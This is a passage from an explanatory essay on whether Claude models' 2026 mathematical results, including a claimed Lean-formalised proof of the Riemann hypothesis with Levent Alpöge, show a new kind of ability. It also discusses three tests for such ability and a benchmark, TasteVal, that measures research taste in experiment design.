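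The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output. If each distinct idea took 1,000 tokens, Claude could have tried about 31,000, which would replace only 15 bits of hints. Breadth and judgement probably contributed more than the number of attempts. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed but that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

Alpöge announced a full proof on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

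The main source on the proof's ideas is a letter by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for simpler number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions.

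Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The proof imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, standard constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to study the primes up to a number $X$, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians. He writes that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him.

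The proof of the Riemann hypothesis somewhat resembles the unit distance proof. In both, the decisive step was to take a known construction and let something people would normally keep small grow without limit. Tsimerman thinks this may be where AI has an advantage, because a model can work on complicated mathematics for longer without being overwhelmed. That would be a human skill taken to an extreme degree. However, the comparison rests on only two cases, and for the Riemann hypothesis it relies on one participant's short description of an enormous proof.

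### Did AI pick the easy problems?

If AI solves only problems that happen to suit it, breadth and search can explain its successes, and its failures on other problems would go unnoticed. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous results up to May came from running models on lists of problems and keeping the ones they solved. Wood adds that readers can't tell from a single published success how often a model has wrongly claimed a proof.

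Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this objection was reasonable until November. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had said for decades that solving it would be the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it to be solved around 2035.

His argument shows that AI can solve a problem that people chose in advance for its difficulty, but not that it used a new kind of ability, since a solution that takes a very long list of hints can still be broken down into hints. In May, Gowers had already bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away as easier than expected. He also thought that anyone looking for a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks would find a difference in efficiency rather than something AI could never do. The new-ability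 view faces the same difficulty, because an ability that only AI seems to have may also turn out to be a difference in efficiency.

### Applying the three tests to the proofs

No person had found any of these proofs, but the first test concerns abilities, and a few people, such as Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman, have had the ability to solve a problem that defeated everyone else. In the five months between July and December, Claude models, with some human help, settled famous questions in algebra, number theory and infinite-dimensional analysis. No mathematician has done that in so short a time. That range and pace are superhuman, but both are consistent with the accumulation view.

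An idea passes the second test if people can follow it and learn to use it, even if nobody would ever have found it. Sawin simplified the unit distance proof by using a single prime where the model had used many, and then worked out why the same method runs into serious difficulties on two related problems. This is good evidence that he had learned the idea, much as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. It doesn't show that he could now find such ideas as often as the model can.

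The Riemann proof hasn't clearly passed yet. Reading it at one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 12 years. But formal proofs include steps that mathematicians normally skip, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. People had already begun studying it by 1 December, when hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

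A proof may also be unreadable just because it is badly written. In August, Alpöge posted a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described it to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Length isn't evidence of a new ability either. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and people understood the method without checking every case.

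On the third test, the accumulation view explains the unit distance and invariant subspace results well, and the record elliptic curves almost completely. Its explanation of the Jacobian map is less certain because nobody can reconstruct the search from the answer. Mathematicians don't yet have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is short enough to judge. The best evidence for the new-ability view would be an argument that experts had studied for years and could check line by line, but couldn't use on any new problem.

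### Choosing which experiment to run

Most research doesn't end in a proof that a computer can check. Scientists also have to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill they often call taste and find hard to explain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming ability wouldn't affect the comparison.

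The researchers compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with the experiments' computing power, so it could make the same progress with less than half as much. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, the best model at the start of the period was less than a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

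Trying more experiments can't explain a result like this, because the model got more out of each unit of computing power. It may still have considered many more possible experiments before choosing one, since considering an experiment doesn't use the computing power needed to run it. Breadth of knowledge probably helped too, because a model can draw on thousands of earlier experiments to avoid repeating their mistakes.

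Research taste isn't a new ability by the first test, since all the experts had some of it. But people have often expected machines to acquire this sort of judgement last. METR's staff would have reason to say that models still lack it, since in November they found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Their finding is compatible with *TasteVal*'s if taste consists of several skills. Researchers can measure how far each attempt at a *TasteVal* task got, whereas the value of a new test depends on what its users need to find out. Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise suggests that a learner would become good at the kind of choice in *TasteVal* much sooner, because it gives clearer feedback.
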